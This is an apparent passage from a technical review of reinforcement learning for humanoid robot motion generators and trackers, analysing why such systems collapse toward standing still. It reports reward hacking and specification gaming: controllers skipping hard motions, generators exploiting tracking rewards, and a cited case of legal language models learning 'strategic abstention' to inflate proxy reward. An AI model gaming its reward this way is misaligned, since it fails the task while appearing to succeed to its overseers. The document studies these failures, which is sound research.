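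Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any fixed β, a large enough gap between the best and second-best reward puts almost all the probability on one strategy. They also show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common penalty, has the same weakness. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward objective. A KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

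GRPO does not optimise exactly this objective. Vojnovic and Yun show that its standardised rewards and its penalty lead to a different formula, which still scales up the base model's probability for outputs with higher advantages. Standardisation also weakens the penalty relative to the advantages as training succeeds. By Mroueh's formulas, the difference in advantage between a success and a failure is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2.07 when three in eight outputs succeed and about 10 when 99% do. He also derives a recursion for the success rate, assuming each round of training finds its exact optimum. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 3/8, successive rounds give about 0.83, 0.89, 0.94, 0.97 and then more than 0.99. The KL weight of 1.0 that Yue and colleagues used may therefore restrain the generator less than it appears to.

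### Which kicks fail

The worked example treats "kick" as a single motion that fails 60% of the time by chance. A generator can produce many different kicks, and the tracker may always complete some and never complete others, which would change the answer considerably.

If each motion either always succeeds or always fails, a binary reward raises the probability of every successful motion by the same factor. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model with its failures removed. In the example, 40% of the kicks survive, along with 70% of the waves and 99% of the standing figures. The optimum is then 44% kicks, 38% waves and 18% standing figures. Completed kicks rise from 24% of all motions to 44%, so the tracking reward has improved the generator even with no text in the reward.

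Real trackers are probably somewhere in between, though Memmesheimer and Behnke's gains from drawing eight samples suggest that much depends on the particular motion. If failure depended mostly on which kick the generator sampled, the ideal optimum would produce less than the near-total collapse that Yue and colleagues saw. Imperfect optimisation is a good candidate for explaining the difference.

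According to Dymetman, training can miss the ideal optimum either because the network can't represent it or because gradient descent fails to find it. A model can easily learn to repeat one valid output, but keeping the base model's whole range of outputs while removing only the failures requires coordinated changes at every token. When β is small, a slight gain in validity outweighs any loss of variety, and the model drifts towards the valid outputs that are easiest to represent.

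He demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot compare the last symbol with the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the sequences it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. It largely abandoned the other valid sequences, although the same model could have stayed much closer to the ideal distribution. Even a version that could represent the ideal distribution exactly collapsed when β was small, because of the path gradient descent took.

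A token-based generator probably represents standing still as roughly one motion token repeated, which would make it one of the easiest outputs to learn. It is unknown whether this happened in the ablation. The explanation would not apply directly to a diffusion generator, which does not produce tokens one at a time.

### Adding a score for the text

Now add a score S for how well the motion fits the instruction, with weight λ, so that the total reward is R(m) + λ S(m, c). In the example, let the kick score 1, the wave 0.2 and standing 0.1. The kick earns 0.4 + λ and standing earns 0.99 + 0.1λ, so kicking has the higher total only when

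λ > (0.99 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.66.

Kicking has a higher total reward than waving from λ = 0.375, and the highest of the three motions above 0.66. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces kicks 99% of the time. The base model's preference for kicking also raises the share of kicks a little, so at β = 0.1 they become more common than standing figures once λ passes about 0.46, even though standing has the higher total reward at that point.

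The threshold varies by instruction. For a spinning kick that the tracker completes only 5% of the time, it rises to about 1.04, so a weight of 1, which is enough for the ordinary kick, would still reward the spinning kick slightly less than standing. The threshold also depends on how well the text score separates the two motions. If standing had a text score of 0.5 for "kick", the ordinary kick would need a weight of 1.18. A generator trained with one fixed weight could therefore follow easy instructions and stand still for hard ones, and an average over the whole test set might hide this.

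A very large weight λ causes a different problem. If S is computed on the generated motion before the tracker runs it, as in the text reward of Yue and colleagues, a failed kick earns λ and a successful stand earns 1 + 0.1λ. Above λ ≈ 1.11, a kick that makes the robot fall scores higher than standing safely. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the robot is real or simulated.

The example also gets overall tracking success wrong. At λ = 1 and β = 0.1, its success rate is about 40%, lower than the base model's 55%, because almost every answer is now a kick. Yue and colleagues found that tracking success with either alignment term was far above the base model's. The likely reason for the difference is again that a real generator can choose among kicks. The text score keeps it kicking, and the tracking reward moves it towards kicks that the robot can complete. The designers wanted this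 result, which depends on both rewards acting on the same samples.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the worked example without a text score, tracking success rises from 55% in the base model to 59% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1, while the share of answers that are completed kicks falls from 24% to 20% and then to 0.6%.

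Research on language models usually finds a less abrupt pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues trained models against a learned stand-in for a larger reward model. As the trained model moved away from the base model, the true reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. The example has no such rise because the kick is less trackable than the base model's average answer, so any training towards trackability makes kicking less likely. If training first removed the kicks that always fail and only later removed the rest, the true reward would again rise and then fall. Among the experiments discussed here, no published training curve for a tracking-only generator shows whether this happens.

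Aouad and colleagues find that the KL divergence by which a model can safely move from its base grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to learn the reward. More comparisons make the learned reward more accurate, so the model can safely optimize it further. A tracking reward does not improve in this way. Running each motion through the simulator a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of R(m), but R(m) would still not depend on the instruction.

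*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that strong optimisation remains useful if large errors in the proxy are rare compared with large gains in the true goal. As the errors become more extreme relative to the goal, optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. With a tracking reward, the misleading case is not rare, since the base model already produces standing figures.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a close parallel in legal reasoning models, which learned what the paper calls strategic abstention. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Standing still is arguably the physical equivalent of declining to answer, though in the ablation the text scores fell well below the base model's rather than staying flat like the legal models' true reward.

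The optima above describe where training would end if it ran long enough. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps, and stopping early acts much like a KL penalty. Under one idealised update rule, the natural gradient, training on R for a time t with no penalty gives a distribution proportional to π_ref(m | c) · exp(t R(m)). This has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with t in place of 1/β. In the example, a model trained until t = 1 would still kick about half the time, and one trained until t = 10 would mostly stand.

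*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often have much the same effect as stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. For the same drift, a penalty yields more proxy reward but no more true reward. If a generator trained only on a tracking reward still follows its instructions, this may be because its training run was short. Longer training with the same settings could produce standing figures.

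## Standing still in controllers trained to follow a fixed motion

The generator that Yue and colleagues trained on tracking alone could replace a kick with a standing figure because it supplied the reference motion. A tracker in training cannot change its reference, so it loses tracking reward if it stands still during a kick. Even so, researchers had found motionless controllers years before RLPF. A better-scoring movement often existed, but training never reached it because early attempts ended in falls, which scored lower than standing still.

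### What a standing figure earns

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy short clips of human movement, from walking to backflips. Their tracking reward is typical of the field. At each step it is

r = 0.65 r_pose + 0.10 r_velocity + 0.15 r_limbs + 0.10 r_centre,

where

r_pose = exp(−2 · sum of squared joint-angle errors)
r_velocity = exp(−0.1 · sum of squared joint-velocity errors)
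r_limbs = exp(−40 · sum of squared position errors of hands and feet)
r_centre = exp(−10 · squared error of the centre of mass).

Angles are in radians and distances in metres. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a very poor one, but never negative.

Suppose the robot is standing while the reference is mid-kick. With invented but plausible errors, the squared angle errors add up to 1.8 and the squared velocity errors to 25, the foot is 0.8 m from its target, and the centre of mass is 10 cm off. The pose term is then about 0.03, the velocity term 0.08, the limb term practically zero and the centre-of-mass term 0.90. The weighted total is 0.12, so standing is clearly a bad way to follow a kick.

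Better behaviour is much harder to discover through training. If the robot lifts its foot 30 cm, the foot is still half a metre short of its target and the limb term is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The robot already has to balance on one leg at this point, but it earns almost no extra limb reward.

Smaller movements have a different problem: an average pose earns partial credit. If one joint in the reference swings 0.5 radians to either side of a middle position, a robot that holds that joint still in the middle and matches everything else earns 79% of the pose term on average. If it swings the joint just as far but a quarter of a cycle late, it earns only 65%. Swinging scores higher than staying still only if the timing error is below a sixth of a cycle.

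### When falling costs more than not trying

A two-second clip at 30 control steps per second has 60 steps, in which the reference might stand for 20, kick for 15 and stand again for 25. A robot that stands throughout earns 0.95 per step while the reference stands and 0.12 per step during the kick, for a total of 44.6. A robot that completes the kick earns the same 0.95 per step while the reference stands and 0.8 per step during the kick, for a total of 54.8. If a robot earns 0.6 per step for the first ten steps of the kick and then falls, its total is 25.0, because the fall ends the episode.

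Standing scores about 10 points less than completing the kick, and falling scores about 30 less. Attempting the kick therefore scores higher on average than standing only if it succeeds at least 66% of the time. An early tracker that succeeds 10% of the time averages 28 points per attempt, so training makes attempts rarer and the tracker practices the kick less.

The table adds other common reward terms to this example, one at a time.

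| Reward | Stand | Complete the kick | Fall | Success rate at which trying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 44.6 | 54.8 | 25.0 | 66% |
| With a survival bonus of 0.5 per step | 74.6 | 84.8 | 40.0 | 77% |
| With a penalty of 20 for falling | 44.6 | 54.8 | 5.0 | 79% |
| With an effort cost of 0.3 per kicking step | 44.6 | 50.3 | 22.0 | 80% |
| With an effort cost of 0.8 per kicking step | 44.6 | 42.8 | 17.0 | Never |

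The survival bonus is the same for a robot that stands and one that completes the kick, so the completed kick stays 10 points ahead and only failed attempts become relatively worse. Effort penalties can be more harmful, because above 0.68 per kicking step, standing scores higher than even a perfectly reliable kick. The percentages are only illustrative, because real training adjusts joint commands gradually instead of choosing among three fixed options, and discounting later rewards somewhat reduces the reward lost in a fall.

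Penalties in practice can be far larger. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the early end of an episode a weight of −200. Its method rewards global position and rotation only at selected keyframes. If each of these terms peaks at 1 before weighting, together they are worth at most 25 points per keyframe, so one failure cancels eight perfect keyframes. The controllers still learned five kinds of jump and two racket strokes, with a success rate of 99.6% on easier variations and 86.8% overall, so a heavy penalty for failure doesn't have to produce a motionless robot. Each episode starts at a randomly chosen keyframe, which probably helps a great deal.

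### Survival bonuses

The clearest numbers come from a running task with no reference motion. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained several simulated bodies from a standard benchmark, including a humanoid that receives 5 points for every time step it stays up. Standing through an episode of 1,000 time steps earns about 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing.

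Mania and colleagues' method changes all the controller's parameters at random, tests the change in both directions and moves towards whichever scores better. With the bonus in place, it found controllers that stood still for the full thousand steps, which they call "likely local optima". They explain that a controller has to risk early falls to learn to run, and the bonus discourages this. They therefore subtracted the bonus during training but kept it for evaluation. Their best running controllers averaged over 11,500 points under the original reward, more than twice what standing still earns.

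Survival bonuses remain in use because they prevent a different failure. If penalties made the average reward per step negative, the robot could raise its score by falling quickly and ending the episode. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for humanoid locomotion, gives the robot a constant reward at each step, partly to discourage early termination and partly to keep the total reward positive.

The height threshold for a bonus matters as well as the bonus's size. *PhySA* (2026) applied a rule from a benchmark humanoid to the Unitree G1. The rule gave a bonus when the body was at least 1.1 m high, but the G1's standing height by the same measure is 0.793 m. The robot therefore never received the bonus and lost 10 points at every step, even when it stood perfectly. With the threshold lowered to 0.610 m, the bonus applied in 94.1% of cases.

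### Early termination and starting states

Peng and colleagues found that letting an episode continue after a fall made difficult skills much worse in training with reference motions, although Mania and colleagues' result might suggest allowing it. Peng and colleagues' normal training ended an episode when the torso or head touched the ground and gave no reward for the remaining time. It also started each episode at a random point in the clip, a method they call reference state initialization, so a character learning a backflip sometimes began in mid-air.

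The table gives the average return as a share of the possible range. For a fair comparison, Peng and colleagues tested every version from the same fixed start and without early termination.

| Skill | Normal training | Fixed starting state | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

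Without early termination, characters could fall and then mime the motion while lying on the ground. This probably earned them some of the pose reward, since many joint angles can be right even when the body is horizontal. Peng and colleagues add that early training then consists mostly of characters struggling on the floor, so the network learns little about the skill.

When every episode started from the same state, the character never learned the full backflip. It made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. This happened because a character that cannot land loses reward by jumping, but it cannot practise landing until it jumps. Starting some episodes in mid-air lets it practise landing before it has learned to jump.

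Neither failure is literally standing still, although the upright hop comes close. The hop earned 92% of the normal version's score, so it would have been hard to tell from the score alone that the flip was missing. Most of the numbers come from a single training run, but Peng and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across several. For the spin kick, the starting state made no real difference.

Ending the episode at a fall thus makes the tracker less likely to lie on the floor but more likely to be cautious. It can also keep training from finding solutions that the designers never considered. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that when Batra and colleagues removed the height cutoff from a walking benchmark in 2024, the humanoid learned to walk without using its feet.

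### Effort and smoothness penalties

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow commands for speed and turning. Low penalties on joint torque and joint speed led to unnatural movement. High penalties led the robot to stand still, which the researchers describe as "already a good local minimum" under those conditions.

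Hwangbo and colleagues kept the robot from learning to stand still by phasing in the penalties. A factor k multiplies every cost except the one for the task itself. It starts at 0.3, and each training iteration raises it to the power of 0.997, so it reaches about 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to move as commanded and then to do so gently. They advise choosing a starting value that prevents the robot from standing still early in training, which a developer can check by watching the first hundred iterations.

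The network outputs target joint positions, which probably contributed to that tendency, because such a controller stands from the start of training, whereas one that outputs torques mostly falls at first. Humanoid trackers also tend to output joint targets, so many of them may begin training close to standing. The penalties that initially favoured standing did not prevent fast movement once the controller had learned it. The final ANYmal controller ran at 1.5 m/s on the real robot, 25% faster than the robot's previous record.

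*Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the motion clips that a strong tracking controller still could not follow after training on them. The robot was a full-size 80 kg humanoid, and the training set had 55,482 clips. Some clips remained unsolved even when the controller trained only on those it had failed to follow.

Jiang and colleagues then removed the penalties for effort and for abrupt changes in the motor commands, but kept those for exceeding physical limits. Success rose from 98.18% to 99.46% on unseen clips from a broad motion collection, and from 91.81% to 95.33% on a harder set of 227 clips. However, the controller became much jerkier. The average squared change between successive commands rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and rapid oscillation increased on 4,309 of 4,319 clips, which made the controller unsuitable for a real robot.

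A separate training loss recovered most of the smoothness. It acts on the network's output, leaves the reward unchanged, and penalises sudden changes in the rate at which commands change, so a large, steady leg swing incurs little penalty. A controller trained this way reached 98.95% and 93.39%, with the command change back down to 0.56. This is good evidence that ordinary effort and smoothness penalties hold back fast movements, but it doesn't show that they cause standing. The original controller usually followed the easy parts of a clip, then failed during large leg movements or while recovering its balance.

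For clips that demand difficult balance, Jiang and colleagues began training under reduced gravity, so that the robot stayed up long enough to learn, and gradually restored full gravity. The success rate on these clips was 92.99%, compared with 90.60% for the original controller. But the version that only dropped the penalties reached 93.61%, so the benefit of reduced gravity shows up only in the average position error, which was 76 mm instead of 81 mm.

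### How far the robot may stray

Many trackers end an episode when the robot strays too far from its reference, even if it is still upright. The *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical current rule, which ends an episode when the height of the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist is off by more than 0.25 m, when the pelvis drifts by more than 0.25 m, or when the body's tilt differs too much from the reference.

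Under such a rule, even a failed attempt in the kick example scores better than standing still. Suppose the reference foot rises past the limit on the third step of the kick, and the standing robot has earned 0.5 on each of those three steps. Its episode ends with 20.5 points, while a robot that follows the kick for ten steps and then falls still gets 25.0. However, a clumsy attempt may also break the limit early, and the tracker then trains on little of the movement it has to learn.

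*Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) compares limits of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 m for a simulated body driven by muscles. Looser limits gave the controller more room to explore. When fine-tuning on a single fast motion, however, the developers found that tighter limits helped stop the controller from exploiting loopholes and skipping the hard manoeuvres.

The experiments in *Stubborn* (2026) come closest to showing a tracker that avoids its task. The humanoid controller has to recover from pushes and falls as well as follow motions, so training ends a failing episode only with a set probability. When that probability was zero, the controller appeared to favour simpler, more stable motions over the difficult parts of the reference. This setting also gave the lowest average joint-position error of those tested, perhaps because a few skipped moments barely change the average over a long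 clip. *Stubborn* interprets the behaviour as a sign of a "reward-hacking tendency" and settles on a probability of 0.005. If the simulator makes this random draw at every control step, the robot has 200 steps on average to recover.

*KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) handles the same conflict with a timer. During recovery, the robot may track badly for 150 consecutive steps, or three seconds, before the episode ends. That is long enough for a robot to stand through the entire kick in *DeepMimic*, which lasted 1.53 seconds. In ordinary tracking, the episode ends at the first violation.

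No single termination limit suits every body. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) trained evolved body shapes rather than humanoid trackers. One family of shapes earned 2.43 points per step when training episodes ended at a height threshold of 0.20, but 1.45 with no threshold. Another family earned between 2.09 and 2.65 at all five thresholds tested.

### Best available score, or stuck on the way?

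Standing still is specification gaming if no controller that performs the intended movement on the given robot has a higher expected return under the reward as written. Even perfect optimisation may then end in standing, so the fault is in the reward. If some feasible controller performs the movement and has a higher expected return, standing is a case of failed exploration, because training did not find the behaviour that the reward already favours.

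To apply the test, a developer needs to find a controller that performs the movement and score it under the original reward. Different starting states or a temporary change to the reward can help produce such a controller. The table gives the results of the test for the cases with usable numbers.

| Case | Score of the unwanted behaviour | Score of the intended behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
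| Generator trained on tracking alone, AMASS test | 0.99, mostly standing | 0.92, with motion alignment | Gaming |
| Benchmark humanoid, Mania and colleagues | About 5,000, standing | Over 11,500, running | Failed exploration |
| Backflip from a fixed start, Peng and colleagues | 0.730, upright hop | 0.791, backflip | Failed exploration |
| Backflip without early termination, Peng and colleagues | 0.379, no successful flip | 0.791, backflip | Failed exploration |
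| Throwing a ball at a target, Peng and colleagues | 93% hits, carrying the ball there | 75% hits, throwing | Gaming |

Gaming was also possible in *DeepMimic* when the reference motion was removed. In the throwing task, a character rewarded only for hitting the target ran towards it with the ball, and hit the target more often than a character that also had to imitate a baseball pitch.

The generator is a less clear case than the table suggests, because the collapsed model scored slightly lower than the model with motion alignment on the CMU test in Isaac Gym. A generator that stood still every time would presumably have scored close to 100%, as expected from the proof that standing can be optimal for a generator.

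ANYmal probably stood still because exploration failed. The controller kept walking as the penalties approached full strength, so training did not push it strongly back towards standing. But walking could itself be a local optimum, and Hwangbo and colleagues do not compare its final cost with that of standing. The Athena-WBC results also leave the question open, because removing penalties changes the reward. Scoring the less restricted controller under the original reward would show whether the penalties made it more rewarding to avoid the fast movements or only made those movements hard to discover.

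*Stubborn* may be an exception among trackers with a fixed reference. If its reward, like its test score, favours low average error, then skipping the hard parts scored better than attempting them and was therefore gaming. The evidence is weak because the developers inferred the skipping from watching rollouts.

Whether standing still is optimal can also depend on the robot. In the kick example with a survival bonus, attempting the kick earns more reward on average than standing once the success rate reaches 77%. If weak motors limit the best possible kick to a 70% success rate, standing is optimal. A stronger robot that can succeed more than 77% of the time would earn more by kicking, even with the same reward function.

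One can reasonably argue that all of this is specification gaming, because the definition by Krakovna and colleagues does not require the best possible score. Designers choose survival bonuses and termination rules knowing that training is imperfect, so a reward that reliably traps ordinary training is a design fault even if its theoretical optimum is fine. After all, Mania and colleagues got their humanoid to run by changing the reward.

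Their paper also shows that a controller can meet a success threshold without taking a step and still score far below the best available. Earlier researchers had counted 2,500 points as success on the humanoid task, and a figure that stands still for 1,000 timesteps earns twice that.

The narrower use is still better for deciding what to do next. More exploration, better starting states or a stronger algorithm can get a tracker past standing still if it got stuck there, but the same changes would make a generator stand more reliably if its reward is highest for standing.

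## Experiments with drift penalties, data rehearsal and graded rewards

A tracking reward doesn't check whether a motion matches the text, but developers can help a generator keep following its instructions by penalising drift from the original model, continuing to train on the original text-motion pairs (rehearsal), or replacing a pass-or-fail reward with a graded one. Most of the generators trained in these ways continued to follow the text, but one system with a graded reward still collapsed almost completely.

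### GenTrack's reward

Ling and colleagues call their system GenTrack. Its generator is a flow-matching model, a relative of diffusion models that turns random noise into a movement in small steps. They retrained an existing human-motion generator on 357,472 text-motion pairs retargeted to the Unitree G1, so it outputs robot poses directly.

In each round, the generator samples several motions for the same instruction, and a tracker tries to follow them. Each attempt gets an execution score

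S = (1 − c) + [eⱼ]₂ + [eₜ/0.5]₂ + 0.5 · [e_d/0.5]₂ + 2 · fall,

where c is the share of the motion that the robot completed, eⱼ its largest joint error in radians, eₜ the average error of its path in metres and e_d the error in how far it travelled. The last term adds 2 for an unexpected fall, and [x]₂ means that x counts for at most 2. The reward is −S.

This reward still ranks standing first. With invented but plausible errors, a standing figure scores about 0.1, a completed kick scores 0.9, and a kick that ends in a fall halfway through scores 6, where lower is better. If the group contains a fall, a completed kick rates almost as well as standing. In a group without falls, GRPO's standardisation scales up the difference between standing and kicking, so it counts fully again.

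Ling and colleagues acknowledge that physical reward alone can favour slow, low-amplitude motions. To counter this, they use a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 to discourage drift from the frozen initial generator. After every two GRPO iterations, they also rehearse the original text-motion pairs in a supervised update with a weight of 1.0. The reward includes no score for text or diversity.

The tracker then trains on equal amounts of generated and recorded motion. In each round, the tracker from the preceding round scores the generator and stays frozen while the generator trains. When Ling and colleagues scored the generator with the tracker still in training instead, success fell from 93.55% to 93.01% and R@1 from 0.782 to 0.777.

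### Removing the anchors

In the test, SONIC, a public tracker for the G1, executed the motions each generator produced for 1,024 held-out instructions. A run counted as a success if the robot's pelvis stayed within 0.25 m of the reference height throughout. The versions below were trained with a different public tracker, ProtoMotions. Key-body error is the average position error of 14 body parts.

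| Version | Success | Key-body error | R@1 | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 92.58% | 0.410 m | 0.774 | 0.023 | 36.38 |
| Both anchors | 93.55% | 0.399 m | 0.782 | 0.020 | 36.37 |
| No KL penalty | 93.84% | 0.389 m | 0.773 | 0.028 | 36.10 |
| No rehearsal | 94.07% | 0.382 m | 0.768 | 0.034 | 35.81 |
| Neither | 94.62% | 0.369 m | 0.749 | 0.051 | 34.68 |

With both the drift penalty and data rehearsal, the generator's motions continued to match the instructions without a text reward. The generator still relied on text, because rehearsal trains it on instructions and matching motions throughout.

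More surprisingly, the version with neither anchor lost only 2.5 points of R@1, although it trained on the tracking reward alone, with nothing to hold it to the instruction. The collapsed model of Yue and colleagues lost more than 60% of its R@1 on both test sets, even though its training included a KL penalty.

These differences are small compared with the likely sampling error. With 1,024 instructions, a single R@1 value has a standard error of about 1.3 points, although testing every version on the same instructions and noise makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. The versions with one anchor removed are therefore hard to distinguish from the initial generator. With neither anchor, FID more than doubled and diversity fell by about 5%, so that version's loss of meaning is probably real. The gains in success are also small, at about 10 more motions with both anchors and 21 with neither.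 Some of the percentages, such as 94.07%, don't equal a whole number of motions out of 1,024, so they may be averages over several runs.

Co-training seems to have contributed little to the generator. When Ling and colleagues kept the original ProtoMotions tracker frozen throughout training, the generator reached 93.95% success, an R@1 of 0.783 and a key-body error of 0.381 m, all slightly better than with co-training. Co-training with SONIC did better still, with 94.43% success and a key-body error of 0.325 m, but the test also used the original SONIC, which may have favoured that version. Oddly, training against a frozen SONIC lowered success in the SONIC test to 90.92%, which is a good reason not to read much into differences of a point or two.

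### Why rehearsal may protect better than a KL penalty

Removing rehearsal did slightly more damage than removing the KL penalty. The two weights are not comparable and the difference may be noise, but there is a theoretical reason to expect rehearsal to work better against total collapse.

In the earlier example, the base model generates a standing figure for the prompt "kick" 10% of the time. A generator that always produces a standing figure therefore receives a KL penalty of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3, multiplied by the penalty's weight. A large enough gain in tracking reward can outweigh this penalty. Rehearsal instead penalises the generator for giving the recorded kick a low probability. For a model trained on log-probabilities, this penalty is −log π(kick | "kick"), which grows without limit as the probability of a kick approaches zero.

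Let κ be the weight of rehearsal and p(m | c) the share of motion m in the data for instruction c. The policy that maximises the tracking reward minus the rehearsal cost is

π(m | c) = κ p(m | c) / (μ − R(m)),

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If the data have the same proportions as the base model, a weight of 0.1 leaves kicks at 10% with rehearsal and about 1% with a KL penalty. At 0.05, rehearsal leaves 5% and the KL penalty less than 0.01%. The share of kicks shrinks roughly in proportion to the rehearsal weight, but exponentially as the KL weight falls.

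Standing still makes up at least 80% of the answers in all four cases, so weak rehearsal would preserve little of the instruction's effect. The calculation is only a rough guide because GenTrack's flow-matching loss is not exactly a log-probability.

### Did filtered fine-tuning collapse?

In GenTrack's generator comparison, a method without reinforcement learning achieved the highest tracking success. Ling and colleagues filtered candidate motions with the original ProtoMotions tracker, then trained the generator on the remaining ones with supervised learning. Success rose from 92.58% to 96.97%. They consider the number misleading because, they write, the outputs "collapse toward low-difficulty motions" that the filtering tracker already handles well.

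"Collapse" is too strong a word for these changes in the scores. R@1 fell from 0.774 to 0.771, a difference of about three instructions out of 1,024. Diversity fell by 0.3%, and FID rose from 0.023 to 0.028, the same as for GenTrack without its KL penalty. The version with neither anchor lost about eight times as much R@1 and had lower success. Ling and colleagues also argue that filtering fits the generator to the biases of one frozen tracker. But the filtering used ProtoMotions and the test used SONIC, so at least part of the gain carried over to a different controller.

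Theory would also predict a small loss of meaning, at least if the candidates were the generator's own samples. Filtering those samples gives Dymetman's ideal optimum for a binary reward, which is the original distribution without its failures.

Still, the motions may have become easier in a way that these scores miss. A knee-high kick, for example, may match "kick" as well as a head-high one. Memmesheimer and Behnke compared their usual generator with TEXEDO, which had trained on motions retargeted to the G1. The robot stayed upright on 97.0% of TEXEDO's first samples and 83.5% of the usual generator's. On squats and bends, TEXEDO reached 93% because its references kept the pelvis higher. The lowest pelvis height was 0.55 m with TEXEDO and 0.35 m with the usual generator. Yet R@1 for the executed motions was almost the same, at 0.09 for TEXEDO and 0.08 for the usual generator. Scores so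 close to chance are a weak test, but they clearly did not reflect how much shallower TEXEDO's squats were.

GenTrack's generator scores don't measure speed or amplitude. Comparing foot heights, pelvis heights and joint speeds for the same instructions before and after filtering would test Ling and colleagues' claim about easier motions.

Filtering does not always raise tracking success either. *FlowHMR*, the system that reconstructs movement from video, fine-tuned its generator on recorded motions that a tracker could follow, and success fell from 78.79% to 78.38%. Perhaps filtering helps more when it removes the generator's own mistakes than when it removes difficult recordings.

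### A learned predictor of tracking success

Before RLPF, Serifi, Grandia and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on tracker feedback in *Robot Motion Diffusion Model*. Their system, RobotMDM, controls a two-legged robot that is 0.84 m tall and weighs 16.2 kg. Simulating every generated motion is slow, and a simulator gives no usable gradient, so they first trained a small network, the critic, to predict how much reward the frozen tracker will collect from a short stretch of reference motion. The critic doesn't take the text as input.

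They then fine-tuned a text-to-motion diffusion model with the loss

L = ‖M₀ − M‖² − β Σₜ v(mₜ),

where M₀ is a recorded motion, M the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy copy and the text, and v(mₜ) the critic's prediction for the stretch of M at time t. The first term is the diffusion model's original training loss, so every step of fine-tuning includes rehearsal. The weight β was 0.001.

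Before and after 400,000 steps of fine-tuning, the scores were as follows.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| R@3 | 0.680 | 0.684 |
| FID | 0.415 | 0.472 |
| Diversity (dataset: 8.958) | 9.074 | 9.170 |
| Critic's total prediction | 8.730 | 9.562 |
| Tracking error, lower-body joints | 16.1° | 11.4° |
| Tracking error, body orientation | 4.1° | 2.3° |

The critic's prediction was the training target, so its rise alone proves little. The tracking errors come from actual simulations and confirm that the motions became easier to follow. For the instruction "subject kicks left leg forward", the original model produced an unbalanced high kick, while the fine-tuned model still kicked, but lower and more steadily.

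The form of the loss suggests why the model did not replace it with standing. Setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

M = E[M₀ | noisy copy, text] + (β/2) ∇V(M),

where V is the sum of the critic's predictions. The first part is the average recorded motion that fits the noisy copy and the text. The critic can move the output away from it only by an amount proportional to β and to the steepness of its own predictions. With a small β, a high kick becomes a lower kick. Under GRPO, a standing figure that appears among the samples can gain probability at the expense of the kick in one update, with no intermediate motions.

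Small shifts could still add up, because the model removes noise in 50 steps when it generates a motion. Serifi and colleagues tested only one value of β, so it is unknown how large β must be before kicks disappear. They also report that when they asked the robot to swim, RobotMDM could not fully resolve the conflict between the text and what the robot can do.

### A tracking reward that did not hurt the text scores

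Liu and colleagues, the critics of RLPF's binary reward, built a graded alternative for their own system, Humanoid-LLA. A language model first breaks down a complex instruction in words, then produces motion tokens. The tokens go directly to a controller without decoding or retargeting. Training uses GRPO with a KL penalty, and the reward has three parts. A format term checks that the answer is well formed, a tracking term scores position and acceleration in simulation, and a distributional term compares the result with the text and a reference motion:

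r_dist = exp(−λₘ ‖E_m(executed) − E_m(reference)‖) + exp(−λₜ ‖E_m(executed) − E_t(text)‖).

E_m and E_t are motion and text encoders like RLPF's, but Liu and colleagues apply them to the motion the robot performed rather than the generated motion. A kick that ends in a fall therefore probably lowers the text reward too.

| Version | Success | R@3 | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 68.6% | 0.331 | 5.13 | 6.67 |
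| No distributional term | 85.3% | 0.342 | 4.60 | 6.89 |
| No tracking term | 76.7% | 0.439 | 2.58 | 7.01 |
| Full reward | 87.6% | 0.447 | 2.63 | 7.12 |

Without the distributional term, the reward had no explicit text score, yet R@3 and diversity rose slightly above the supervised model's. RLPF's ablation had the opposite result. Training without the tracking term raised success by eight points, whereas training RLPF on text alignment alone had lowered it. A likely reason is that the reward scored the executed motion.

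These results may make the tracking term look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues evaluate in the robot's motion space. If their text scores also come from executed motions, fewer falls would raise those scores even if the generator followed the instruction somewhat less closely. The tracking term may also contain some information about the instruction. Because the controller receives tokens instead of decoded poses, the position term may compare the robot with the recorded motion for that instruction. A robot that stood still would then lose reward whenever the recording contained a kick.

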